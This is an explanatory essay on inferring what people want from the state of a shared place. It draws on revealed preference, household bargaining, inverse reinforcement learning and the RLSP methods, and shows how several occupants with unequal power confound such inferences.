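# Whose preferences does a shared, contested environment encode?

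## What does it mean to read preferences from the state of a place?

People change the places they use, and the changes carry information about what they want. A household settles on a temperature, the editors of an online encyclopedia argue over an article until it stops changing, and a parliament writes a tax code. Several fields try to infer preferences from results like these. Economists estimate the tastes and bargaining power of family members from what the family buys. Machine-learning researchers write programs that infer what someone values from how they keep a room, so that a household robot can leave the right things alone. Philosophers argue about whether putting up with an outcome is evidence of preferring it. The inference is hardest where the people who made a place wanted different things and had unequal power to get them, because the result then reflects bargaining strength,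 resignation and accident as well as their wishes.

Ana, Ben and Chloe rent a flat together. One winter afternoon, while all three are out, a stranger lets himself in. The thermostat reads 21 °C, a padlock hangs on one kitchen cupboard, and outside a strip of bare earth runs across the lawn towards the bus stop. These details are part of the flat's *state*, which is a full description of the place at one moment, without the history that produced it. What can the stranger conclude about the tenants?

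Quite a lot, if ordinary human ability is any guide. In a review of the psychology, *Traces of Our Past*, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) divide the task into detecting that somebody was there, reconstructing what they did, and explaining why they did it. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, tested the idea with cookie crumbs. They showed 40 adults 23 plans of rooms, each with one or more doors, three possible destinations and a single pile of crumbs, and asked which door the visitor had used and where the visitor was heading. Their model scores each pair of door and goal by adding up the walks that could connect them:

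p(door, goal | scene) ∝ Σ over walks of p(scene | walk) × p(walk | door, goal)

The first factor describes how actions leave traces, and the second describes how people pursue goals. The model's answers correlated with the participants' at 0.94, and the two also matched when the evidence was ambiguous. In one room, the crumbs showed where the visitor had gone but not which of two doors he had used, and participants divided their confidence between the doors much as the model did. The correlation fell to 0.76 when participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one visitor or two had left them. The experimenters also made the task easier by telling participants that visitors walk directly to a single goal. The stranger in the flat can't assume that, and he has to interpret traces left by three tenants.

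### Five ways a feature can come about

The reading of 21 may be what all three tenants like, what Ana wants and the other two put up with, or a compromise that is nobody's favourite. All three happen in real homes. For *Thermostat wars?*, Sintov, White and Walpole (2019) collected two weeks of daily diary entries from 112 people in Ohio, each reporting for a shared household. They counted 55 days with an agreement about the temperature, 58 with a compromise (the occupants began by disagreeing and ended by agreeing) and 31 with an unresolved conflict. People were less likely to report that anyone had adjusted the thermostat on days with a conflict, so a reading that never moves is poor evidence of contentment. Women reported being too hot or too cold on more days than men did (0.77 against 0.21 on average), which the researchers take as a sign that the settings favoured men. They could not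 test whether men were getting their way, because they had only one reporter per household and no record of who started each discussion.

The path across the lawn is different, because each walker wanted to reach the bus and probably none of them wanted a path. Helbing, Keltsch and Molnár simulate how such trails form in *Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems*. Every footstep makes the ground a little more comfortable to walk on, regrowth slowly reverses this, and walkers are drawn both towards their destination and towards existing trails. At first everyone walks straight. Then the busier lines attract more walkers, the neglected ones grow over, and the trails merge into a shared network on which most people make a small detour. The model reproduces a trail system on a Stuttgart campus, including an odd island of grass in the middle. Such a network can look designed, but it is a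 side effect of people walking to their destinations. It favours the connections that carry the most traffic, so frequent walkers shape it more than occasional ones without anybody having bargained.

Rainwater, rather than people walking, may also have stripped the soil. Whether a regular pattern is evidence of a person depends on what else could have made it. Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, had 60 adults listen to notes from a musical staircase behind a curtain and judge whether a ball or a cartoon character had come down it. When the steps were arranged so that a rolling ball would play a descending scale, people who heard that scale favoured the ball (−0.72, on a range from −2 to +2). When the steps were out of order, the same scale made them favour the character (+1.07).

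The tenants may have agreed on the padlock to keep bleach away from a visiting child, or a previous tenant may have left it there, even though it looks like the clearest case of one person imposing a wish on the rest. Some objects are also messages. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe people leaving a small item on a seat to claim it, or placing an object to discourage others from taking a certain path. These messages work only because other people read them, so the owner has a reason to place the objects strategically.

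A feature may therefore result from a shared wish, an imposed wish, a compromise, an unchosen side effect or a natural process, or from several of these together. For example, a compromise between a leaseholder and a lodger who cannot afford to move is partly an imposition.

### From choices to a ranking

Economists have a well-developed method for inferring preferences from choices. Suppose Ana lives alone and chooses the temperature of her home. She picks 21 degrees over 19, 21 over 23, and 19 over 23. The ranking 21, 19, 23 explains all three choices. A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer attributes to someone because it would explain the choices observed. The method requires those choices to be consistent. If Ana takes 21 when 19 is available, she must not take 19 on another occasion when 21 is also available. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed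 preference. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) explains that if an observer knows the single option a person would pick from each possible menu, a ranking that fits all the picks exists exactly when the picks satisfy this axiom.

Passing the test does not guarantee that the ranking is the person's own. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, a manager receives two candidates' files in a pile and chooses A. The observer concludes that the manager prefers A to B, but the manager always takes the top file, regardless of its contents. Failing the test can also be sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple out of politeness but would take it if there were also an orange in the basket. Economists and philosophers have also criticized the method more broadly, especially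 its use on people with few options.

Scholars disagree about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Mentalists reply that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so a choice can at most be evidence of a preference. The mentalist definition is more useful for contested places, because under a choice-based one we could say little about a tenant who never gets to touch the thermostat. In the mentalist sense, a *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes, which is a fact about that person and may explain what they do.

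### What a state leaves out

A record of a choice contains at least a set of options and the one that someone took. A stranger who sees only the state of a place has neither. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one can still treat the state as a choice, as if the occupant had picked it from all the states the place could have been in. If shoes stand in a neat row by the door, for example, someone lined them up. But the observer has to guess which states were possible, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. If the landlord has capped the heating at 21 degrees, a tenant who wants 25 may set it to 21, and an observer who doesn't know about the cap could conclude that the tenant prefers 21.

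The reading also doesn't show who chose the temperature. If three people could have turned the dial, it may reflect only the preference of whoever touched it last. Sintov and colleagues point out that energy researchers, themselves included, often take a household's consumption to represent the preferences of one occupant. The order of events is lost as well. A thermostat turned down from 24 to 21 after a quarrel shows the same temperature as one turned up gradually from 18 over a cold week. Rubinstein and Salant argue that order matters even when one person is choosing alone, since someone who takes the first acceptable item on a list can choose differently when the list is rearranged.

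Even a complete record of choices needs interpreting. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, states that choices reveal what people value only relative to the options they had, what they knew, and how their actions change the world. If an analysis omits a constraint, its estimate of what people value may wrongly include the constraint's effects.

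The state of a place can still be evidence of what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a place where people have been acting is "already optimized for what humans want". In their example, Alice has been walking for some time around a room with a fragile vase in the middle. If the vase is intact, she was probably taking care, since relatively few ways of moving around the room would have spared it. The carpet doesn't show whether she liked walking on it, because it would look the same either way. Shah and colleagues built this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It needs a model of how the room behaves by itself, since otherwise it could hardly separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. The example also has only one person whose preferences could have shaped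 the room.

### Rewards, noise and what data can settle

Programs of this kind represent what a person values as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state a number. Ben's might award 2 points for a tidy living room and subtract 1 for every degree away from 20. A tidy room at 21 then scores 1, and an untidy one at 20 scores 0. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the task of inferring the rule from behaviour. An observer who sees Ben tidy up before he adjusts the thermostat, evening after evening, infers that tidiness is worth more to him than one degree. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Multi-agent* IRL infers a separate reward function for each of several people whose actions affect one another.

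Nobody acts perfectly on their rewards, so most methods assume approximately rational, or *Boltzmann*, choice. The probability of taking an option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where r is the reward, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Offered the two rooms above, Ben takes the tidy one half the time if β is 0, about 73% of the time if β is 1, and about 95% if β is 3. The formula makes costly mistakes rare and cheap ones common. It does not cover mistakes that always lean the same way. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who eats at a doughnut shop on two occasions out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. A method that allows only for random noise infers a taste for doughnuts. Their model also allows for temptation by whatever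 is close at hand, and it gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would narrow it to one value. The scale of Ben's rewards is not identifiable, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. A less obvious ambiguity arises if Ben discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. Suppose his reward function gains a bonus of 4.5 for every step that ends in the kitchen and a penalty of 5 for every step that begins there. Each bonus is followed one step later by a penalty worth 4.5 after discounting, so the two cancel and he behaves as before, although his reward function is quite different. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem behind this example. When an observer knows the discount factor and how actions change the world, adjustments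 of this form are the only ambiguity left in the rewards, and observing more behaviour in the same setting cannot remove it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, for agents who choose with this kind of noise, observing behaviour under the same rewards but with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can remove it.

### When several people made the state

Economists call an outcome *Pareto-efficient* if no change would benefit one person without harming another. Suppose only Ana and Ben share the heating, and Ana is happiest at 18 degrees and Ben at 22. A setting of 16 is inefficient, since both would gain from turning the heating up. Every setting from 18 to 22 is efficient, including 18 and 22 themselves, where one person gets their ideal temperature and the other gets no compromise.

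To say where in that range a household ends up, economists often assume that it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities (the economists' counterpart of rewards). A member's *Pareto weight* is their weight in that sum, and economists often read it as power. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from a person's favourite temperature, the household settles on the weighted average of the favourites, and a reading of 21 means that Ana has a weight of one quarter. But if Ben's favourite is really 24, the same reading means that the two have equal weight, and if both of them like 21, any weights fit. The stranger cannot tell these households apart, however long he looks at the dial. He might learn more from a *distribution factor*, something that changes power within a group without changing what its members want or can afford. Moving the lease from Ben's name to Ana's might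 be one.

An arrangement can be stable, and entirely the work of the people who live with it, even though all of them would prefer a different one. Suppose Ben adds a padlock to the kitchen next to Ana's. Both tenants would most like to pool their food, their second choice is for both to lock it up, and they least like the quarrels that follow when only one shares. Rubinstein and Salant use a game with this structure. Two locked cupboards are a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own, because neither tenant gains by unlocking alone. They are not Pareto-efficient, because both tenants would be happier if both unlocked. The tenants' choices never reveal that they prefer pooling to locking, because neither controls the other's cupboard.

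### Cause, preference and entitlement

A receipt or a neighbour might reveal who put the first padlock on the cupboard. What each tenant wants is a separate question. Ana may want privacy or may only be tired of losing her cheese, and Ben may resent the lock or never have noticed it. Whether the padlock should stay depends on other things, such as whose food is inside and who pays for it. Weights don't establish how much anyone should count, either. A Pareto weight of one quarter describes how much Ana's comfort did count. Its counterpart in public policy, the *social welfare weight*, is the value that a policy implicitly places on one more unit of money for a given group of people.

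Even perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences would not settle the question, because people's preferences can differ from their interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes one view of welfare on which people do better the more their wishes come true. This view is hard to defend when people's wishes rest on false information or are wishes to harm others. Excluding such wishes risks paternalism, since somebody has to decide which ones to exclude. Another view measures welfare by happiness, but critics object that this measure favors arrangements in which people are content despite being oppressed. People also choose for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. If Ben leaves the heating at 21 because Chloe is ill, he has chosen the setting and prefers it all things considered, but he is still too hot.

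## How can a program infer one person's preferences from a room?

Suppose Ana lived in the flat alone. Any human influence on it would be hers, so the stranger would have no bargaining or unequal power to untangle. Shah and colleagues designed Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) for this easier problem. In their version, Alice has been acting in a room for some time when someone switches on a household robot. The robot has a description of the room's current state and a model of how the room responds to actions, but no record of what Alice did. RLSP searches for the reward function that makes the current state most probable.

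RLSP dates from 2019, and its original experiments used only small simulated worlds. Newer household systems work differently, but RLSP is still useful to study because every step from a state to a preference is explicit, which makes it easier to see where the inference can go wrong.

### Adding up the histories

RLSP describes each state s by a list of features, f(s), such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Her reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = θ · f(s), so learning what she values means finding the weights θ. A weight of −2 on broken vases would subtract two points from her reward for each broken vase at every step.

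Alice takes T steps, and a step matters mostly for what it leads to. RLSP therefore extends the Boltzmann rule from single choices to sequences:

Qₜ(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Vₜ(s) = ln Σ over a of exp Qₜ(s, a)

πₜ(a | s, θ) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

The Q-value of an action is the reward of the present state plus the expected value of the next state. V is the value of being in a state before choosing an action. The policy π gives the probability of each action, and mistakes that lose more value are again less likely.

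The robot observes only the last state, s₀. The probability of that state, if Alice's weights were θ, is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over histories ending in s₀ of [ p(start) × Π over steps of π(a | s, θ) p(s′ | s, a) ]

For every sequence of states and actions that ends in this room, the program multiplies the probabilities of the starting point, Alice's choices and their effects. It then adds up the products.

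RLSP then adjusts θ a little at a time in the direction that raises this probability. That direction is the gradient:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over histories of p(history | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(history | θ)

The last factor is what ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would compute if the robot had watched that history. When each action has only one possible outcome, this factor equals the feature counts along the history minus the counts expected from someone with weights θ who starts in the same state. If the histories that could have produced this room contain fewer broken vases than a person with the current weights would leave behind, the weight on broken vases goes down. When outcomes are partly random, a further term corrects for luck, because Alice chose each action without knowing its outcome.

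Listing every possible history is impractical even in a tiny world, because five possible actions over 20 steps make about 95 trillion sequences. RLSP instead moves through time one step at a time and keeps running totals for each state, which works as long as there are few enough states to list. It also starts by assuming that every weight is probably near zero, so a weight moves away from zero only if the room contains evidence for it.

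### Why the vase is evidence and the carpet is not

In a simpler room than Shah and colleagues', an intact vase can be strong evidence of what Alice prefers. She crosses the room ten times, each time taking one of two equally short routes, one of which knocks over and breaks the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives all ten crossings with probability 1 in 1,024. If breaking it would lose her 3 points, she avoids it about 95% of the time, and it survives with probability 0.62. An intact vase is about 630 times as likely if she cares this much as if she doesn't care. If she would gain 3 points by breaking it, the probability that it survives is less than 1 in a trillion.

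An ordinary carpet keeps no record of footsteps, so the corresponding ratio is 1 and the carpet provides no evidence. But Jeon and colleagues give the example of a carpet that would show wear. If it is pristine after months of people passing through, they must have been avoiding it, and the robot can infer that it should avoid the carpet too.

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains that a program can infer Alice's preferences from the effort she has put into a room. Few reward functions would lead her to make the effort of keeping a vase intact in a busy room, so an intact vase suggests that she wants it that way. Dust settles on the vase under most reward functions, so the program has no need to suppose that she likes dust.

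### Tests in small worlds

A reward inferred from a room usually gives that room a very high score, so a robot that maximised it would often stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore also gave the robot an instruction that deliberately left out something Alice cared about, and had it maximise a weighted sum of the instruction and the inferred reward. They compared RLSP with three alternatives. The first robot followed the instruction alone, the second lost points for any change to the room's features, and the third lost points for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing, a penalty called relative reachability.

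The table shows what happened when the robot knew where Alice had started.

| Test | Instruction alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | failed | passed | passed | passed |
| Moving toy train | failed | failed | passed | passed |
| Apples in a basket | failed | failed | failed | passed |
| Batteries, complete instruction | passed | passed with a small penalty | passed with a small penalty | passed |
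| Batteries, incomplete instruction | failed | failed | failed | passed |
| Vase far from Alice's route | failed | passed | passed | failed |

In the toy-train test, a train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP put a negative weight on broken trains and none on the train's position, because Alice's wishes about its position would not help explain the room.

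The apple test had no instruction. The basket started empty and now held two apples, so RLSP inferred that apples belong in baskets and kept picking them. It also gave a small positive weight to carrying apples, which was not part of the true reward.

In the battery test, the train stops unless someone puts in a new battery every ten steps, and one of the two batteries is gone. Both penalties treat using up a battery as damage. RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train to run, but also that she dislikes having batteries around, because the two preferences explain the missing battery almost equally well. The robot behaves correctly under either one. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the program learned what Alice wanted, and a robot that acted on the inferred dislike in another room might throw batteries away.

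RLSP failed to protect the far-away vase. Alice's shortest route from her corner to her door went nowhere near it, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot walked through it on the way to its own destination. In the simpler room, if an indifferent Alice took the dangerous route only once in a thousand crossings, the vase would survive ten crossings with probability 0.99, so finding it intact would be almost no evidence that she cared about it.

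Oddly, the robot did better here when it did not know where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with every starting state equally likely. Alice might then have started at a door from which the shortest route ran through the vase, so the intact vase became evidence that she had avoided breaking it, and the robot avoided it too. In the original vase room, the program had inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets, because most routes to her door crossed one, and this inference disappeared when the start was unknown. Otherwise, not knowing the start mainly weakened the inferences. For instance, the basket might already have held an apple or two, in which case Alice had picked fewer and cared less about them.

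The program also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. After two crossings of the simpler room, for example, an intact vase would be only 3.6 times as probable if she cared about it as if she didn't. If the program assumes too long a time, it still infers correctly what to leave alone, but its inferences about what to do get worse. If Alice had collected only two apples in 100 steps, the program would infer that she hardly wanted apples. In the battery room, she would have had to wait until the 98th step to insert the battery, which no reward function explains well. At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have by following the instruction alone. These results are reassuring for worlds of a few squares, but Alice is invented, and the researchers chose both her wishes and the rooms she left behind.

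### Simulating backwards

A walking robot's joints can take too many positions for a program to keep a running total for each. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact sum over possible pasts with a sample of them. Its program, Deep RLSP, starts from the observed state. One neural network predicts the action that led there, another predicts the state before that action, and the program repeats these two steps until it has a short history. Both networks train on examples from a simulator that runs forwards.

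Deep RLSP then makes each adjustment to the weights in three steps. First, it simulates backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along the way. Second, it simulates forwards from the earlier state it reached, using the behaviour its current weights imply, and adds up the features again. Third, it subtracts the forward total from the backward total and uses the difference to adjust the weights. If the current weights favour breaking vases but the observed vase is intact, the vase will be intact in the backward simulations and broken in the forward ones, so the subtraction lowers the reward for breaking it.

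Another network, rather than a designer, now supplies the features. It learns from recordings of mostly random movement to compress each state into 30 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Lindner and colleagues could not let a network learn the whole reward from the observed state, because a single state contains too little information, so the network might reward only that exact state.

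In their experiments, the "person" was a program trained on a known reward, and Deep RLSP received one, ten or 50 snapshots of that program's behaviour. They compared Deep RLSP with a much simpler method that ignores the past and rewards the robot for resembling the snapshots. The scores below are for single snapshots, averaged over three runs, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Task | Program trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance only |
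|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged "half-cheetah" running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) |
| Half-cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) |
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) |

Resemblance alone was enough to make the half-cheetah run, and it clearly beat the full method at running backwards. A body in mid-stride already contains most of the information the robot needs. Given the size of the error, the pole result looks like one good run and two failures. An established imitation method, which was also given the actions, scored 1,000 on the pole but below zero on both running tasks.

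Simulating the past helped more with an unusual skill. From one snapshot of the half-cheetah balancing on its front leg, which included the speed of each joint, Deep RLSP learned to balance and edge forwards, though it sometimes fell over. The resemblance method did not produce similar behavior. The skill had no score, so Lindner and colleagues judged the results by watching videos. Jumping was harder to learn because a snapshot of a body in mid-air is compatible with many different jumps, and Deep RLSP needed 50 snapshots to match the original closely.

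When rerun in the small worlds with the features that designers had supplied, Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had. The resemblance method copied how the room looked, so it inferred that the remaining battery should stay unused, even though the missing battery was evidence of what Alice had been doing.

Deep RLSP simulated at most ten steps into the past because errors in its backward model accumulated, and results got worse when the researchers tried 30. A lived-in room may have months of history.

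### The state as something chosen

Jeon and colleagues' way of reading a state, as if the occupant had picked it from all the states the place could have been in, leads to a different formula. It scores each state by r̄(s), the average reward of all the histories that end there, counting every history equally, and then applies the Boltzmann rule directly to states:

P(s | r) = exp(β r̄(s)) / Σ over s′ of exp(β r̄(s′))

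This change from RLSP can greatly alter the strength of the evidence. If the only two states in the simpler room are "intact" and "broken", and β is 1, an indifferent Alice leaves the vase intact with probability 0.5, and an Alice who would lose 3 points by breaking it leaves it intact with probability 0.95. The intact vase is therefore only 1.9 times as probable if she cares, compared with 630 times under the step-by-step calculation. RLSP adds histories together, so its result depends on how few of them spare the vase. Averaging removes the number of histories from the calculation.

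The formula puts different kinds of evidence in a common format. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration, a push on the robot's arm and a press of its off switch as choices of the same kind. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities. Alice might leave a vase intact by luck, but if she also pushes the robot's arm away from it, the combined evidence that she wants it intact is much stronger.

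### What the method takes for granted

RLSP assumes that one person produced the state. It also needs a model of how the world works, which nobody can learn from a single state. Deep RLSP still depends on a simulator for the same reason. A designer has to supply the right features, because RLSP cannot infer a preference for a feature it wasn't given. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in a real environment many people act at once and constrain one another. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different tasks, but neither group tested this.

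Both programs also assume that Alice's behaviour is close to the best way of satisfying her own preferences. A messy room then looks like evidence that mess doesn't bother her. Lindner and colleagues concede that if a room were messy because Bob was too busy to clean it, his ideal level of tidiness would be hard to infer. A fuller model could include Bob's other tasks, but most of those happen outside the room.

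The assumption that human effort produced the state fails for oxygen. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, and it does, but not because of human action. Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP would not infer this preference, however strongly everyone holds it. The air would contain oxygen whether or not Alice wanted to breathe, so its presence is not evidence for one reward function over another. They consider this a minor problem for household robots, but a potentially important one for more capable systems that could affect things nobody has ever had to maintain.

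Shah concludes in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that a state is best suited to showing what should stay unchanged. Shah also warns that the inferred reward has a "status quo bias" towards the room as it is, so a robot that has to change anything will usually also need other evidence.

### What came after

More recent work mostly adds evidence to the final state instead of trying to infer more from it alone. One approach is to measure more of the room's present state. Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Reversed Imaging*, note that an ordinary photograph is compatible with an unlimited number of past events. They used ordinary, heat and ultraviolet cameras to record 100 scenes in which people sat down, touched things, moved objects or left liquids and other residues. A chair stays warm after somebody gets up, and skin oils show under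 ultraviolet light. Combining these traces narrows down what happened, but the recordings cover only about three minutes after contact, and the traces can show that someone sat on a chair but not why.

Other researchers record actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning what works, without assuming that the person already acts well. The method requires observing what the person does at every step. *FileGram* (2026) takes a similar approach to adapting an AI assistant to a computer user. It uses the order in which the user opens, creates and reorganises files, as well as changes to their contents, so the final state of the folder is only part of the evidence.

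Language models can also use general knowledge about what people want. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether AI agents could discover unstated requirements by exploring a simulated phone or home. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents should keep any that have no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The researchers had discarded any scenario that all their leading models passed, and stronger models have appeared since the results came out in February.

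Some research on household robots infers people's preferences from where they put things. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected six arrangements of pantries, fridges and other furniture from each of 72 people. A program receives five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and has to place the remaining objects. Their best program, which uses the language model GPT-4, matched the person's own placement 59% of the time. A program that used only the partly filled furniture matched it 37% of the time, and 31% in kinds of furniture it had not trained on. That program did not use a language model, which probably explains some of the gap. Another program that used GPT-4 but only one earlier arrangement matched 44% of placements, so seeing more of a person's past arrangements probably helps too. Perfect accuracy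 may be impossible, because the same person sometimes put the peanut butter on different shelves.

These programs predict where an object will go without necessarily explaining why. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025) propose four reasons that a robot could use in planning: an object fits the space, it is easy to reach if people use it often, it is near things used for the same task, or it is where most people would look for it. They found that people distinguish these reasons. A planner that used participants' own priorities produced arrangements close to those the participants made, which makes the four reasons a better-founded replacement for RLSP's hand-picked features.

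Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, question whether the objects already in a room are where the user wants them. Their system, APOLLO, trains a small model on one user's past arrangements and consults a language model when the small one has high uncertainty. It can also leave an object unplaced. On Ramachandruni and Chernova's data it reached 61%, a slight improvement. In a second test, Collin and Ayub deliberately misplaced one of five objects, or two of ten, and accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. But a language model generated the users and rooms for that test, and random mistakes are easier to filter out than another person's consistent habits. Collin and Ayub leave homes with more than one user to future work.

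## What does that method find when several people shaped the room?

RLSP explains a room by the wishes of one occupant. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben share the flat and the thermostat reads 20 °C. As before, each person's discomfort is the square of the distance from their ideal temperature, which is a for Ana and b for Ben. If Ana's Pareto weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the household chooses the temperature x that minimises

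w(x − a)² + (1 − w)(x − b)²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so w(x − a) + (1 − w)(x − b) = 0, and therefore

x = wa + (1 − w)b

Very different households produce a reading of 20:

| Household | Ana's ideal | Ben's ideal | Ana's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compromise | 18 | 22 | 0.5 |
| Ana has more power | 19 | 23 | 0.75 |
| Ana decides alone | 20 | anything | 1 |
| Full agreement | 20 | 20 | anything |

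Infinitely many other combinations of ideals and weight give the same reading, since any a below 20 and any b above it will do so with a weight of w = (b − 20)/(b − a). The stranger has one equation and three unknowns. If he learned both ideals, he could solve for w, unless the ideals were equal. A distribution factor could also help, under conditions economists have worked out.

Even if w were known, it would not measure power alone. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal power, but Ana's discomfort grows three times as fast as Ben's. Her effective weight is then 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so ideals of 19 and 23 again lead to 20 degrees. The stranger would mistake her greater sensitivity to temperature for greater power.

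A program that assumes one occupant concludes that this person likes 20 degrees. Rearranging the household's total discomfort shows what the program misses:

w(x − a)² + (1 − w)(x − b)² = (x − 20)² + w(1 − w)(a − b)²

The first term on the right is the discomfort of a single person whose ideal is 20. The second measures the disagreement. It is 4 for the equal compromise, 3 when Ana has more power, and 0 under full agreement. It is also 0 when Ana decides alone, however cold Ben is, because his discomfort then has no weight. Since the second term doesn't contain x, it doesn't affect which temperature the household chooses and can't be inferred from the reading.

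### A vase that one person guards

The thermostat setting ends up at a weighted average of what two people want, but a vase is either there or not. Suppose Ana treasures hers and would lose 5 points if it were removed, while Ben finds it hideous and would gain 5. Ben has tried to remove it ten times, and Ana has stopped him each time, so it is still on its shelf.

A program that assumes one occupant treats this room like the simpler one from the previous section, where one occupant had ten chances to break a vase and spared it every time. An occupant who values the vase at θ points spares it on each occasion with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). If RLSP starts by assuming that weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of θ is about 1.6. The program therefore infers a mild liking for the vase, which matches neither tenant's preference nor their average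 of 0.

The estimate depends on how long the stalemate has lasted, not on how strongly anyone feels. It would be 0.7 after two attempts and 3.4 after 100. If Ana lived alone, the vase's long survival would be good evidence that she liked it, but here the program's confidence that the occupant likes the vase rises each time Ben tries again to remove it.

A robot that acted on this estimate would walk around the vase, which suits Ana. If Ben then asked it to clear the shelf, it would weigh his instruction against a preference it had attributed to "the occupant", and it would have no reason to ask whose vase it was. Signs that Ana had guarded the vase might not correct this mistake. If she locked it in a cabinet, a program that assumes one occupant would probably infer that the occupant likes locked cabinets.

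### Shared background, different tasks

Shah and colleagues suggest one way to extend RLSP to several people. They would split a person's reward into a task, such as reaching the black door, and a background of things to leave alone, such as unbroken vases. If several people with different goals had made the environment, they would share the background but not the tasks, which could allow a program to tell the two apart. The robot could then combine the background with its own instructions and ignore the earlier tasks. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe the background as "in large part shared across many humans", and add that one person whose task changes over time might also be enough.

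The idea is plausible for breakable things. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each cross the simpler room ten times, on different errands. If all three would lose 3 points by breaking the vase, it survives with probability 0.23. If only Chloe is indifferent, it survives with probability 0.0004, about 630 times less. One careless tenant is enough to break a vase, so an intact one is good evidence that everybody takes care, provided everybody had the chance to break it and nobody was guarding it.

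Separating background from tasks still requires an extra assumption. If the program adds 2 points for some feature to the background and subtracts 2 points for the same feature from every tenant's task, each tenant's total reward and behaviour stay the same. A designer could rule this out by assuming that tasks concern only destinations. Without an assumption like this, if all the tenants leave by the same door every morning, the program may treat a liking for that door as part of the background.

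Later researchers have tested related ideas on recorded behaviour, which is much richer evidence than a final state. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that infers constraints shared across tasks. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The program is given the reward for each task and recordings of an expert performing it. If the expert avoided behaviour that would have earned more reward, the program infers that a constraint forbids it. With only one task, it tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Experts doing several tasks visit more places, and their recordings show that more of this behaviour is harmless. In simulated control problems, the method identified constraints that a learner with one task would struggle to find.

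Identifying the constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues show that it can take as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action, so a world of 20 squares and five actions could need 100. The constraint must also have reduced each expert's reward. An expert who had no reason to go near the plates provides no evidence about them, just as Alice provided none about the far-away vase.

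*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the requirement that the program be given each person's reward. Its method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with similar preferences. It then marks a state as forbidden only if doing so makes every group's behaviour more probable, and learns separate preferences for each group. The experiments use a simulated grid.

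None of this settles the dispute over Ana's vase, which is about the background itself. When Ana guards the vase, it survives whether or not Ben cares about it, so the factor of 630 shrinks to about 1. A model that assumes a common background would still conclude that both tenants want the vase kept. Requiring every group's behaviour to fit might not help either, because Ana always stops Ben, so he ends up avoiding the vase as reliably as she does. The split works for concerns that people share, but a program can't tell from the room alone which concerns those are.

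### One reward function for many raters

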